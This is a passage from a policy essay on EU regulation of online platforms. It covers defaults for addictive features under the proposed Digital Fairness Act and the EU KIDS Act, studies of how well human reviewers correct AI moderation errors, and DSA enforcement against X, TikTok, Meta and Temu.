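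The proposal does not define "excessive". National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* suggests that a company's own data may settle the point, because a company that tested and refined a feature to increase viewing time can hardly claim not to have foreseen the result. A court or regulator could demand such evidence, and a refusal could count against the company. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a breach of these rules would be unfair in itself, so regulators would not have to prove that a missing off switch had distorted anyone's decisions. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover in the largest cross-border cases.

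The four features do not include ranking. An adult who switched them all off would still see posts in the order the platform's model predicted would hold their attention, though with pauses. To change the order, they would also have to switch to the feed without profiling.

### Should the features start on or off?

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, still have to agree on the DFA. Its opponents in Parliament want these features off by default. The Commission considered and rejected that option. Its impact assessment cites disruption to business models and consumers' experience, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, defended the decision as proportionate. "For adults, we want choice and transparency," she said, adding that many consumers want these features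 (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*).

Media companies had made a similar case in April. News Ghana's *European Media Giants Warn EU Digital Law Must Target Big Tech* describes a letter in which a trade association whose members include Disney and Canal+ argued, with other media groups, that autoplay and recommendations are not harmful in themselves and bring in vital revenue. They have a point about differences between services, since the next episode of a series someone sat down to watch is not much like an endless supply of clips from strangers.

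Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, objects that an off switch hidden in the settings makes users responsible for resisting a design that companies built to defeat their choices. Her group wants addictive features to require explicit consent and non-personalised recommendations to be the default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, called the opt-out a "historic mistake". Liesbet Sommen, a Belgian Christian Democrat, asked why adults should not get the protection the Commission proposes for children.

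Outside Parliament, EDRi, an association of European digital rights groups, had asked in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) that features encouraging people to spend time or money be off by default. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argues that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of a business model that depends on engagement. If so, companies have little reason to make the settings that turn off these designs easy to find.

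Both sides claim public support. Virkkunen can point to how much people use autoplay, but it is on by default, so this shows little about what they would choose. EDRi's adviser Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal points to the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred opt-in. That figure leaves out those who opposed action, and people who answer a consultation on consumer law are hardly typical.

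Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies make the controls so tiresome that people blame the law. The concern is fair, but it applies at least as much to opt-in. Cookie consent is opt-in, and companies show the banners because they want people to say yes. If autoplay were off by default, apps would have a strong reason to keep asking users to turn it on. The DFA's planned ban on repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision would help if regulators enforced it.

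The proportionality argument is weaker than it appears. Under opt-in, an adult who likes autoplay, such as the nurse who wants videos until two in the morning, would lose only the few seconds it takes to turn it on. Companies would lose money mainly from people who never turned it on, and it is not obvious that the law should protect that income.

### The EU KIDS Act

The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would set one minimum age across the EU for opening a social media account without a parent, rather than rely on an off switch for minors. The Brussels Times' *New EU plan seeks sweeping restrictions on under-18s' use of social media* describes different rules for each age group.

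| Age | What the proposal would allow |
|---|---|
| 3 to 12 | No social media, but child-friendly video services through a parent's or guardian's account |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" linked to a parent's or guardian's, with limited contacts and one hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | An account of their own, without addictive features |

For users under 18, services could not use reward tricks, send notifications during sleeping hours or offer infinite scroll without stopping points. AI companions and chatbots would be off by default and could not simulate relationships in ways that create emotional dependency. The proposal would also ban profiling-based feeds that draw minors into "rabbit holes" of harmful content, according to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*. Minors could adjust and reset their recommendations, but their safety would no longer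 depend on their doing so.

The largest platforms would have to submit a plan to the Commission and an independent auditor showing that their services are safe by design. This would reverse the 15-year-old's situation, because the platform would have to show that its ranking did not lead teenagers to self-harm videos before anyone had to prove that it had hurt her.

All this depends on the platform knowing her age. Platforms would verify age for new accounts, but for existing ones they could estimate it from signs such as when the account was created or whether it has a credit card. A girl who gave a false birth year at 11 might pass for an adult and get the adult version, with autoplay on and an off switch somewhere in the settings. The default for adults therefore affects minors too, which is a practical argument for opt-in even if adults can look after themselves.

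### Whom the tools help

User tools work best for people who have a definite aim and a control that matches it. Someone who wants to stop one person's messages can block that person. Dutch users who dislike profiled feeds can now choose a feed of the newest posts and keep that setting. The adults who set their own time limits also benefited, because they already wanted to use their phones less.

Warnings and settings do much less for people who are tired, distressed, very young or unaware of a problem, and parents do not reliably make up for this. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's parent company, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used the app and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had accounts linked to its parental controls. The parents who use these controls are probably not the ones whose children most need help.

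### How to compare opt-out with opt-in

A randomised trial could settle much of the argument over the DFA. A platform would assign adults to one of three versions of its app for several months. The first version would start with autoplay, streaks and the other listed features on, and the second would start with them off. The third would require users to choose when they first open the app, with neither option preselected. The switch for these features would be equally easy to find in every version, and the app would remember the user's choice and not ask again.

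| Invented result | Features on after three months |
|---|---|
| Start on | 94% |
| Start off | 12% |
| User must choose | 45% |

With these numbers, the default would account for a difference of 82 percentage points, so both the 94% and the 12% would be almost useless as evidence of what people want. The group that had to choose would provide the best evidence, but it was nearly evenly split, so the decision would depend on which mistake does more harm. If 90% of that group had chosen to have the features on, Virkkunen's argument would look much stronger.

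Researchers should measure sleep, time spent and whether people regretted that time, as well as preferences. They should report heavy users separately, because an average drop of a few minutes might hide an extra hour of sleep for someone who had been watching until dawn. One experiment gives some reason to expect an effect on viewing. When Brennan Schaffner and colleagues had Netflix users turn off autoplay, they watched less per day and in shorter sessions. However, the experiment had only 76 participants, and Netflix has far less to scroll through than TikTok.

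## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

When software wrongly closes an account, the user cannot restore it by changing a setting and depends on a reviewer to notice the mistake. To measure how well reviewers do this, researchers need to know how many of the software's mistakes reviewers correct and how many of its correct decisions they wrongly overturn. Platforms and regulators rarely publish either number.

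Reviewers can trust software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

### Experiments in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much borrowed money to return, so the researchers knew how each had performed and paid the professionals accordingly.

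About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third had advice from a fair AI system, which did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from a discriminatory one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair system's. Professionals who chose alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared among those advised by the fair system and became a preference for men among those advised by the discriminatory one.

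However, the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when the advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The discriminatory system influenced their choices only weakly, but it did so in the same direction for everyone, which was enough to change which applicants did well.

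People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 participants four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates for interview. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When simulated AI advice favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. In some conditions, the advice swayed even people who thought it was poor.

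The two results may differ because of the task. Wilson and colleagues made the work histories about equally good, so participants had little else to judge by, whereas the European professionals could see differences in education, income and interview scores. A moderator looking at a borderline post is probably in a situation closer to that of the American participants.

In an earlier study with similar findings, *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 members of the public to predict whether American defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if a court released them. Participants who saw a computer's risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and the more confident people were, the worse they did. Scores that suggested a higher risk also moved their predictions about 26% more for Black defendants than for white ones. Green and Chen's *The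 Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a second experiment, on bail and loans, in which nearly every way of presenting a score made people more accurate than they were without one. But they could not tell how accurate the score was, and did not rely on it more when it was more accurate.

### A more encouraging result from Denmark

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search its database for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, the recruiters have first seen a list of AI recommendations, which they can use or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared the rates at which women and men were selected across 58,765 vacancies. In the table, a value of 1 would mean equal rates.

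| Who selected the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters, choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters, searching without the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters, using the list and then searching further | 0.85 |

Having humans check the AI's shortlist gave a fairer result than using either humans or the AI alone. Closer attention seems to have helped, because the candidates recruiters contacted were a more balanced group than those they had only glanced at.

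Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, rather than having it assigned at random, so the vacancies in each row may differ. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the candidates suited the job, and Kaya works for Jobindex. Still, the recruiters were professionals doing their ordinary work over 27 months, which makes it hard to maintain that human oversight never corrects bias.

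### From job applicants to posts

Results from hiring and lending apply only in part to platforms. Recruiters choose between people, while a moderator decides whether one post breaks a written rule, which more often has a right answer. Moderators apply the same rules all day, and anyone handling a complaint may be able to read the user's explanation. These conditions should make mistakes easier to spot. But moderators often have seconds instead of minutes, and by the time a user complains the software has already acted, so the reviewer must undo a decision rather than ignore advice. Platform reviewers probably also find it hard to tell when software is wrong, but the percentages from hiring and lending do not apply to them.

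The experiment closest to moderation tested people who report posts, not the staff who receive the reports. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, showed 450 people an imitation social media feed with two posts that broke German criminal law, for example by inciting crime or selling drugs. Participants had to report each post under the right legal provision. One group worked alone, a second had an AI assistant that recommended one provision and gave a reason, and a third had an assistant that set out arguments for and against several. In both assisted groups, the researchers made the assistant wrong about one of the two posts.

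| | AI recommends one provision | AI gives arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Participants correct when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Participants correct when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The five-point difference in the middle row could be due to chance, but the 28-point difference above it could not. So an interface can greatly affect how many errors people catch, while adding perhaps half a minute per case. That is little extra time for a user reporting one post, but a great deal for a company with millions of cases.

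Participants had the most trouble when the AI's answer was wrong but plausible, such as incitement to crime in place of hate speech. They did much better when the answer was irrelevant. This is discouraging for human review, because better software will probably make fewer absurd mistakes, leaving mainly the plausible ones.

Seeing arguments on both sides did not make participants more lenient. When the AI suggested too broad an offence, 92% of participants given these arguments chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those given a single recommendation, though the difference could be due to chance. Sekwenz and colleagues count these choices as over-removal, which is debatable because the posts were illegal.

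Reviewers may also accept flags for problems they would not have noticed themselves. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes five people checking AI-made video advertisements for faults such as a product that looked wrong. They accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products. But when two reviewers checked 60 of the advertisements without seeing those findings, their marks supported only 46% of them. The AI may have identified real faults that people overlook, or people may have deferred to it. This small study cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A platform that measures only how often moderators agree with its software would not detect this difference between reviews done with and without the AI's findings.

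### Why rare errors are hard to fix

Fairly good reviewers can leave a platform with more errors than it started with, as in the earlier example of 1,000 suspensions, and this happens more easily when errors are rare. In an invented case, software removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly, and reviewers then check every removal.

| Invented example | Number | Share reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
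| Wrong removals | 500 | 40% | 200 errors fixed, 300 left |
| Right removals | 9,500 | 5% | 475 new errors |
| **Total errors** | **500 before review** | | **775 after review** |

These reviewers do better than chance, since they are eight times as likely to reverse a wrong removal as a right one. But there are 19 right removals for every wrong one, so even with a low rate of mistakes on the right ones, they reverse more right removals than wrong ones.

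Let *e* be the share of removals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong removals that reviewers reverse, and *w* the share of correct removals that they reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. If *c* is 40% and *w* is 5%, more than 11% of removals must be wrong for these reviewers to help. If only 5% of removals are wrong and *c* is still 40%, reviewers help only if they reverse less than about 2% of the correct removals.

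More accurate software makes the reviewers' task harder. If only 100 of the 10,000 removals were wrong, the same reviewers would fix 40 errors and create 495 by reversing correct removals.

This count treats every error as equally bad. If wrongly removing a post does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as wrongly restoring one, the 200 corrections prevent more harm than the 475 new errors cause. A ratio that high is easy to believe when the restored posts are mostly spam, but not when they are recruitment videos for a terrorist group.

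The example also shows that the overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer reverses, is hard to interpret. Here it is 6.75%, and 70% of the reversals are mistakes. A rise in the rate could mean that the software has got worse, or that reviewers have become more careful or more careless.

Reviewers do far more good if they look mainly at cases that are likely to be wrong. Suppose 40% of people appeal when the software wrongly removes their posts, and only 3% appeal when the removal is correct. That produces 485 appeals, 200 of them justified. The same reviewers would fix 80 errors and create about 14, so the total number of errors would fall from 500 to 434. But nobody would review the posts of the other 300 people with a good case, because they didn't appeal.

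Software can also pick out cases for people to check. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested this on tweets. In every language, the detection models it tested would have either taken down a lot of harmless material or missed a substantial share of the hate if they had removed posts by themselves. The models were better at ranking posts so that moderators could start with those most likely to be hateful and to spread. In a simulation, roughly 1,000 moderators working this way could prevent most exposure to hate in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. Platforms reported having fewer moderators than high moderation rates would require, although the study estimates that employing enough would cost less than the maximum fines regulators can impose.

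### What the EU's appeal figures show

According to the European Commission, users in the EU appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. That rate covers only the decisions users chose to appeal, so it doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall. In the invented example, 41% of appeals were justified although the software was wrong only 5% of the time, because people with a good case were more likely to appeal. The reversal rate can also understate the error rate. For example, a spammer with a thousand accounts may appeal every decision automatically, while a teenager whose video was wrongly removed may just post another.

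A reversal also does not prove that a human reviewed the post, and the Commission's figures do not show who or what reviewed the appeals. EU law requires qualified staff to supervise complaints, but a platform could still use a newer model to recheck a disputed post, or restore a whole batch of posts after finding a fault in a filter. Some of those reversals might be excellent decisions, but they would not be evidence about human reviewers.

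Outside dispute bodies offer a more independent check. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, is based on the right in Article 21 of the DSA and covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) records 2,907 decisions in which its staff could see the disputed content. They overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of these (59%).

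| What the platform had done | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left up content that someone had reported | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed a user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |

The 59% therefore mainly reflects posts that platforms left up. Almost half of the 2,907 decisions concerned reported hate speech that was still online. For removals, the overturn rate was highest under the rules on restricted goods, where Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 out of 100 platform decisions.

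The results for suspensions are less encouraging. Appeals Centre Europe made another 7,378 decisions by default, in the user's favour, because the platform had not sent the content. Counting these as overturned decisions would give an overturn rate of 88%, although nobody had judged the posts. Most of the default decisions concerned suspended accounts. Users sent in more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, and the staff saw the relevant content in fewer than 150. Some platforms said they could not find the post that had led to the suspension, or sent the user's profile text instead. Since the dispute body cannot force a platform to act, many of these users won their disputes but got nothing as a result.

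Figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, need the same care. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that platforms' decisions were unjustified in 84.4% of the cases User Rights concluded. But in disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the post, 66% of the decisions rested on missing information. Where User Rights could review the legal substance, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time. The outcome on the platform matched User Rights' recommendation in about 90% of cases at TikTok and 13% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and have an interest in showing that it is needed, though the figure for Meta reflects poorly on the system.

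These rates show that many contested decisions look wrong to an outsider who reads the post, so there are plenty of errors for a good reviewer to catch. They don't measure how well the platforms' human reviewers perform, because a moderator may have confirmed an overturned decision, or software may have made it alone.

### The people who do the reviewing

Much of this work falls to contractors. HuffPost Greece's *Meta* reports that former moderators in Kenya who reviewed posts for Meta have described post-traumatic stress and other serious mental illness, and say they earned as little as $1.50 an hour for watching extremely graphic material. People in that state are unlikely to review carefully late in a shift, after hundreds of videos, though the studies here do not measure how many errors such conditions cause.

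Meta is replacing many moderators with AI. In March 2026, it announced that it would rely less on outside firms, which have included Accenture, and more on systems built on language models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests for human review, and Meta aimed to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* sources cited in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta*.

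In November, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, leaving "skeleton teams". They said that the software handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase may reflect more takedowns, or more people knowing where to report them. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), one employee said that even users who know somebody at Meta now struggle to reach a person who can help.

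Meta replies that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. This weakens the case for having a person make the first decision, and automation has the separate benefit of sparing people from watching beheadings. But the figures are averages, so the software could be much better than people in English and worse in Amharic. They also compare AI with people and don't show whether AI followed by a person does better than AI alone, which is what matters for appeals. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* notes that, according to Meta, people will keep a large role in appeals over accounts.

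In August 2025, a week before staff were due to vote on union recognition, TikTok also announced cuts that a union expected to affect about 300 people in its London trust and safety department. Thubron's *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators, replaces them with AI* reports that earlier cuts had affected about 150 workers in Berlin and 500 in Malaysia. TikTok said at the time that AI identified and removed over 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules. It has since closed a Nashville office that housed moderators, cutting about 250 jobs, according to 92Q's *DMV LOCAL RECAP*.

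If a platform uses the same language model for the first decision and the appeal, the second check may add very little. A model that mistakes a marzipan grenade for a weapon will probably do so again unless the appeal includes new information, such as the baker's explanation. A different model or a human reviewer might do better, but the platform would have to test both.

### What has helped reviewers

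In the reporting experiment, arguments on both sides helped people catch AI errors. In the résumé experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly someone links concepts such as race and status. Taking the test raised their selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%. A platform could try something similar with moderators who judge dialects or religious dress, although a single exercise before a short experiment is weak evidence of how it would affect moderators after months on the job.

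Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals from the European experiment, who said they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, so reviewers who suspect that their company wants fewer reversals may well reverse fewer decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

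A small study of real oversight work suggests that feedback also matters for motivation. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their corrections changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the job more interesting, and they liked sharing cases with colleagues. They still doubted that they had any effect, understandably, because the team used their feedback to update the AI only once. The researchers did not measure whether tutors caught more errors when they enjoyed the work more.

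### A test that a platform could run

A platform could build on the test described earlier, in which reviewers check cases that experts have already judged. The experts would judge a random sample of posts, including ones the software had left alone, without seeing what the software or any moderator had decided. They would need to speak the language of each post and set aside cases they could not agree on.

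The platform would then slip these cases into moderators' normal queues, a few per shift over several months. A special test session would be easier to organise, but people who know they are being tested will probably take more care. The share of wrong decisions also has to stay realistic, because moderators may normally see hundreds of correct decisions in a row and would soon learn to expect mistakes if half the decisions in a queue were wrong.

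Each case would go at random to one of four groups. Reviewers in the first would see the software's verdict, those in the second would see only the post and the user's explanation, and those in the third would see arguments for and against. In the fourth, a different AI model would do the review. The platform would compare each group's decisions with the original ones and publish, separately for each language, the share of errors corrected and the share of correct decisions wrongly reversed. It should also decide beforehand how much worse it considers a wrongful suspension than a wrongful restoration, or it will be tempted to choose the weighting that makes the results look best.

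Suppose reviewers given arguments for both sides reversed 60% of the wrong removals and 1% of the right ones. In the invented example, they would fix 300 errors and create 95, cutting the total from 500 to 295. That would be good evidence that the review works. If the second AI model did even better, the company could no longer defend human review for its accuracy and would need other reasons for it, such as giving the baker someone who can explain the decision and answer her objections.

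## Do legal duties change what platforms do?

Few companies publish figures on their own mistakes unless they have to. Since 2011, companies have been expected under the UN Guiding Principles to find and repair the harm they do, but they face no penalty if they don't. For platforms, the most serious test of this voluntary approach came in Myanmar.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. For years before that, soldiers, politicians and nationalist monks had used Facebook to portray the Rohingya as animals and invaders.

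A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2018 that Facebook had been a "useful instrument" for spreading hatred in Myanmar, where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. It did not determine how much of the violence the posts had caused, and called for an independent inquiry to examine this. It regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in the country.

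Facebook had meanwhile commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. When it published the assessment in November 2018, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. The assessment was the kind of due diligence the UN Guiding Principles describe, but it came more than a year after the expulsions began.

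Amnesty International went further in 2022, arguing that Facebook's ranking had itself spread the hatred because hateful posts drew so many reactions. If so, Meta contributed to the harm and owes the victims a remedy under the UN Guiding Principles. Amnesty relied partly on leaked documents in which Facebook's own staff warned that ranking by engagement favoured divisive posts. The argument is plausible, but the warnings were mostly about Facebook in general, and a firm estimate of the ranking's effect would require records of what feeds in Myanmar contained in 2017.

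Facebook did change some things. In August 2018 it removed accounts and pages with almost 12 million followers, including those of the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's army, and by the end of that year it had about 100 reviewers who spoke Burmese. It banned the army altogether after the coup of 2021. But in March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved them all. The group withdrew the advertisements before anyone saw them. Eight is a small sample, but five years after the Rohingya were expelled, one would expect Facebook to have caught at least a few.

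Rohingya refugee groups in Bangladesh asked Facebook to pay for a $1 million education project in the camps. Facebook refused in 2021, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy, though the refugees were asking for a remedy, not charity. Other Rohingya sued the company in California that December for at least $150 billion. Neither the request nor the lawsuit had produced any money when Amnesty published its findings in September 2022.

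### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

Meta's best-known voluntary check is the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020. Meta must follow the Board's rulings to restore or remove a post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and enforcement. Meta must respond to these recommendations but may reject them.

The Board cannot award compensation or order Meta to change how its feed ranks posts, so it could have done little for the refugees or for the 15-year-old whose feed filled with self-harm videos. It also decides very few cases. In 2023 it received almost 400,000 appeals and issued 53 decisions.

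In December 2025 the Board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the Board had made. That is a high rate for advice a company is free to ignore, but a clearer sentence in the rules counts as much towards it as a new way of detecting errors, and decisions on which Meta never asked for advice are left out. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. The Board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily.

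### From risk report to fine

The DSA's duties on the largest platforms are compulsory, and the European Commission enforces them in stages.

1. **Risk assessment.** Every year the company examines what harm its service may do.
2. **Mitigation.** It takes measures against the risks it has found.
3. **Audit.** An outside firm, which the company chooses and pays, checks each year whether the company has met its duties. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.
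4. **Investigation.** If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings, demand internal documents and inspect offices.
5. **Preliminary finding.** The Commission sets out its provisional view and the changes it wants. The company can read the file and reply. It can also offer commitments, and if the Commission makes these binding, the case ends without a fine.
6. **Decision and fine.** The Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators sit, and can then fine the company. The company must also present a plan for ending the breach. It can appeal to the EU's General Court.

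By 3 December 2026 the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*, a German news report. It fined X €120 million over transparency, and the online shops Temu and AliExpress €200 million and €550 million over illegal products. Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, calls the AliExpress penalty the largest under the DSA so far. The Commission has not yet fined any company over what its feed recommended or how long it kept people watching.

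### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission found three breaches at X (Chan, 2025, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*). X sold blue checkmarks for $8 a month without properly checking who was behind each account, although users had learned to read the mark as proof of identity. Its database of advertisements was slow and hard to use. X also put unnecessary barriers in the way of researchers who wanted public data.

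X appealed in February 2026, arguing that the Commission had violated its right to due process, and in September the US government asked the court for permission to support the appeal, as Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports. But X also changed the label on its checkmarks from "verified" to "premium" and promised researchers free access to public data.

The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026, even though the European Board for Digital Services had called the original version "overall inadequate" (Pala, 2026, *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*). The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that the Commission responded to this criticism by clarifying several points for X to consider. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit.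 By then, researchers may have waited more than three years since the investigation began in December 2023 for data that the law already entitled them to.

### Addictive design on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram

On 6 February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". According to Computer Weekly, it wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

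The Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports that the Commission believed Meta had ignored available information on how much time minors spend on its apps at night. The Commission wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement. Meta disputes the allegations, and a fine could exceed €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

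In July, the Commission asked Meta to turn these features off by default, but four months later it rejected the same default for adults in the proposed Digital Fairness Act. The two positions can be reconciled, because the act would cover every company with such features, including film services, while the DSA case concerns two apps whose risks the Commission has examined. But Meta's lawyers will surely ask why the Commission considers the default proportionate for Meta when it found it disproportionate for everyone else.

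### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The finding of 6 November 2026 comes closest to the 15-year-old's situation. The Commission believes that TikTok did not properly assess how its "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes", in which watching a few videos about sadness or weight loss leads to a stream of them. It also considers TikTok's safeguards ineffective. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* gives the most telling reason, which is that the algorithm attaches more weight to viewing time than to requests to see less of something. If a girl presses "not interested" but keeps watching the next such video, the algorithm mostly treats her as wanting more.

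The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time would be a much bigger change than adding another control. A senior EU official admitted that the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

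TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. Deutschlandfunk's *Tiktok widerspricht Vorwüfen der EU-Kommission* (2026) gives its more specific reply, that it proactively deletes videos promoting eating disorders or self-harm and offers a feed without personalisation. Both claims may be true, but they don't answer the charge. A video in which someone says they feel lonely breaks no rule, and shouldn't, but the alleged harm comes from seeing 200 such videos. The feed without personalisation helps only users who switch to it.

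### Slow decisions and quicker settlements

None of the three findings on feeds and addictive design had led to a decision by early December 2026. The Commission fined Temu about ten months after issuing a preliminary finding against it, and X after about 17 months. If TikTok's cases take as long as X's, a decision on addictive design would come in mid-2027 and one on rabbit holes in spring 2028. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024, so some users who were 15 then have since turned 18.

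Critics call this timid. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. Its concern about courts is understandable, since X has appealed and the US government has asked to join the case, but its approach is still hard to explain to parents.

Negotiation can be faster. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people with points for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened proceedings, TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and by August it had made a binding promise not to bring them back anywhere in the EU. This is the clearest case so far in which the DSA led a platform to remove an addictive feature, though the feature was new, limited to two countries, and not TikTok's main source of income.

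On 30 November 2026 the Commission also made a set of promises by Meta binding. Facebook and Instagram users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. People who appeal against a removal will be able to give their reasons in a text box and attach three files. The Commission provisionally found that users could previously appeal but could not explain why.

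Meta has four months to make these changes. They are modest but visible to users, and they should improve human review by giving the reviewer something to read. The process has been slow, as the Commission opened that case in April 2024.

A fine does not necessarily solve the problem either, because a company can improve its risk assessment without reducing the risk. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu for assessing its risks badly. In November, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission provisionally found that Temu's safeguards were inadequate too. For example, Temu could close one of a trader's shops for selling unsafe goods while the trader's other shops stayed open.

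### Do the platforms' figures add up?

Outsiders depend heavily on data from the companies to judge whether these duties work. The DSA requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to the Commission's public database and to publish reports with totals. In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard forms for the reports so that people could compare the totals with the database.

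*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 with all 630.27 million records they sent to the database for that period. The table shows decisions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, which should be the same in both sources.

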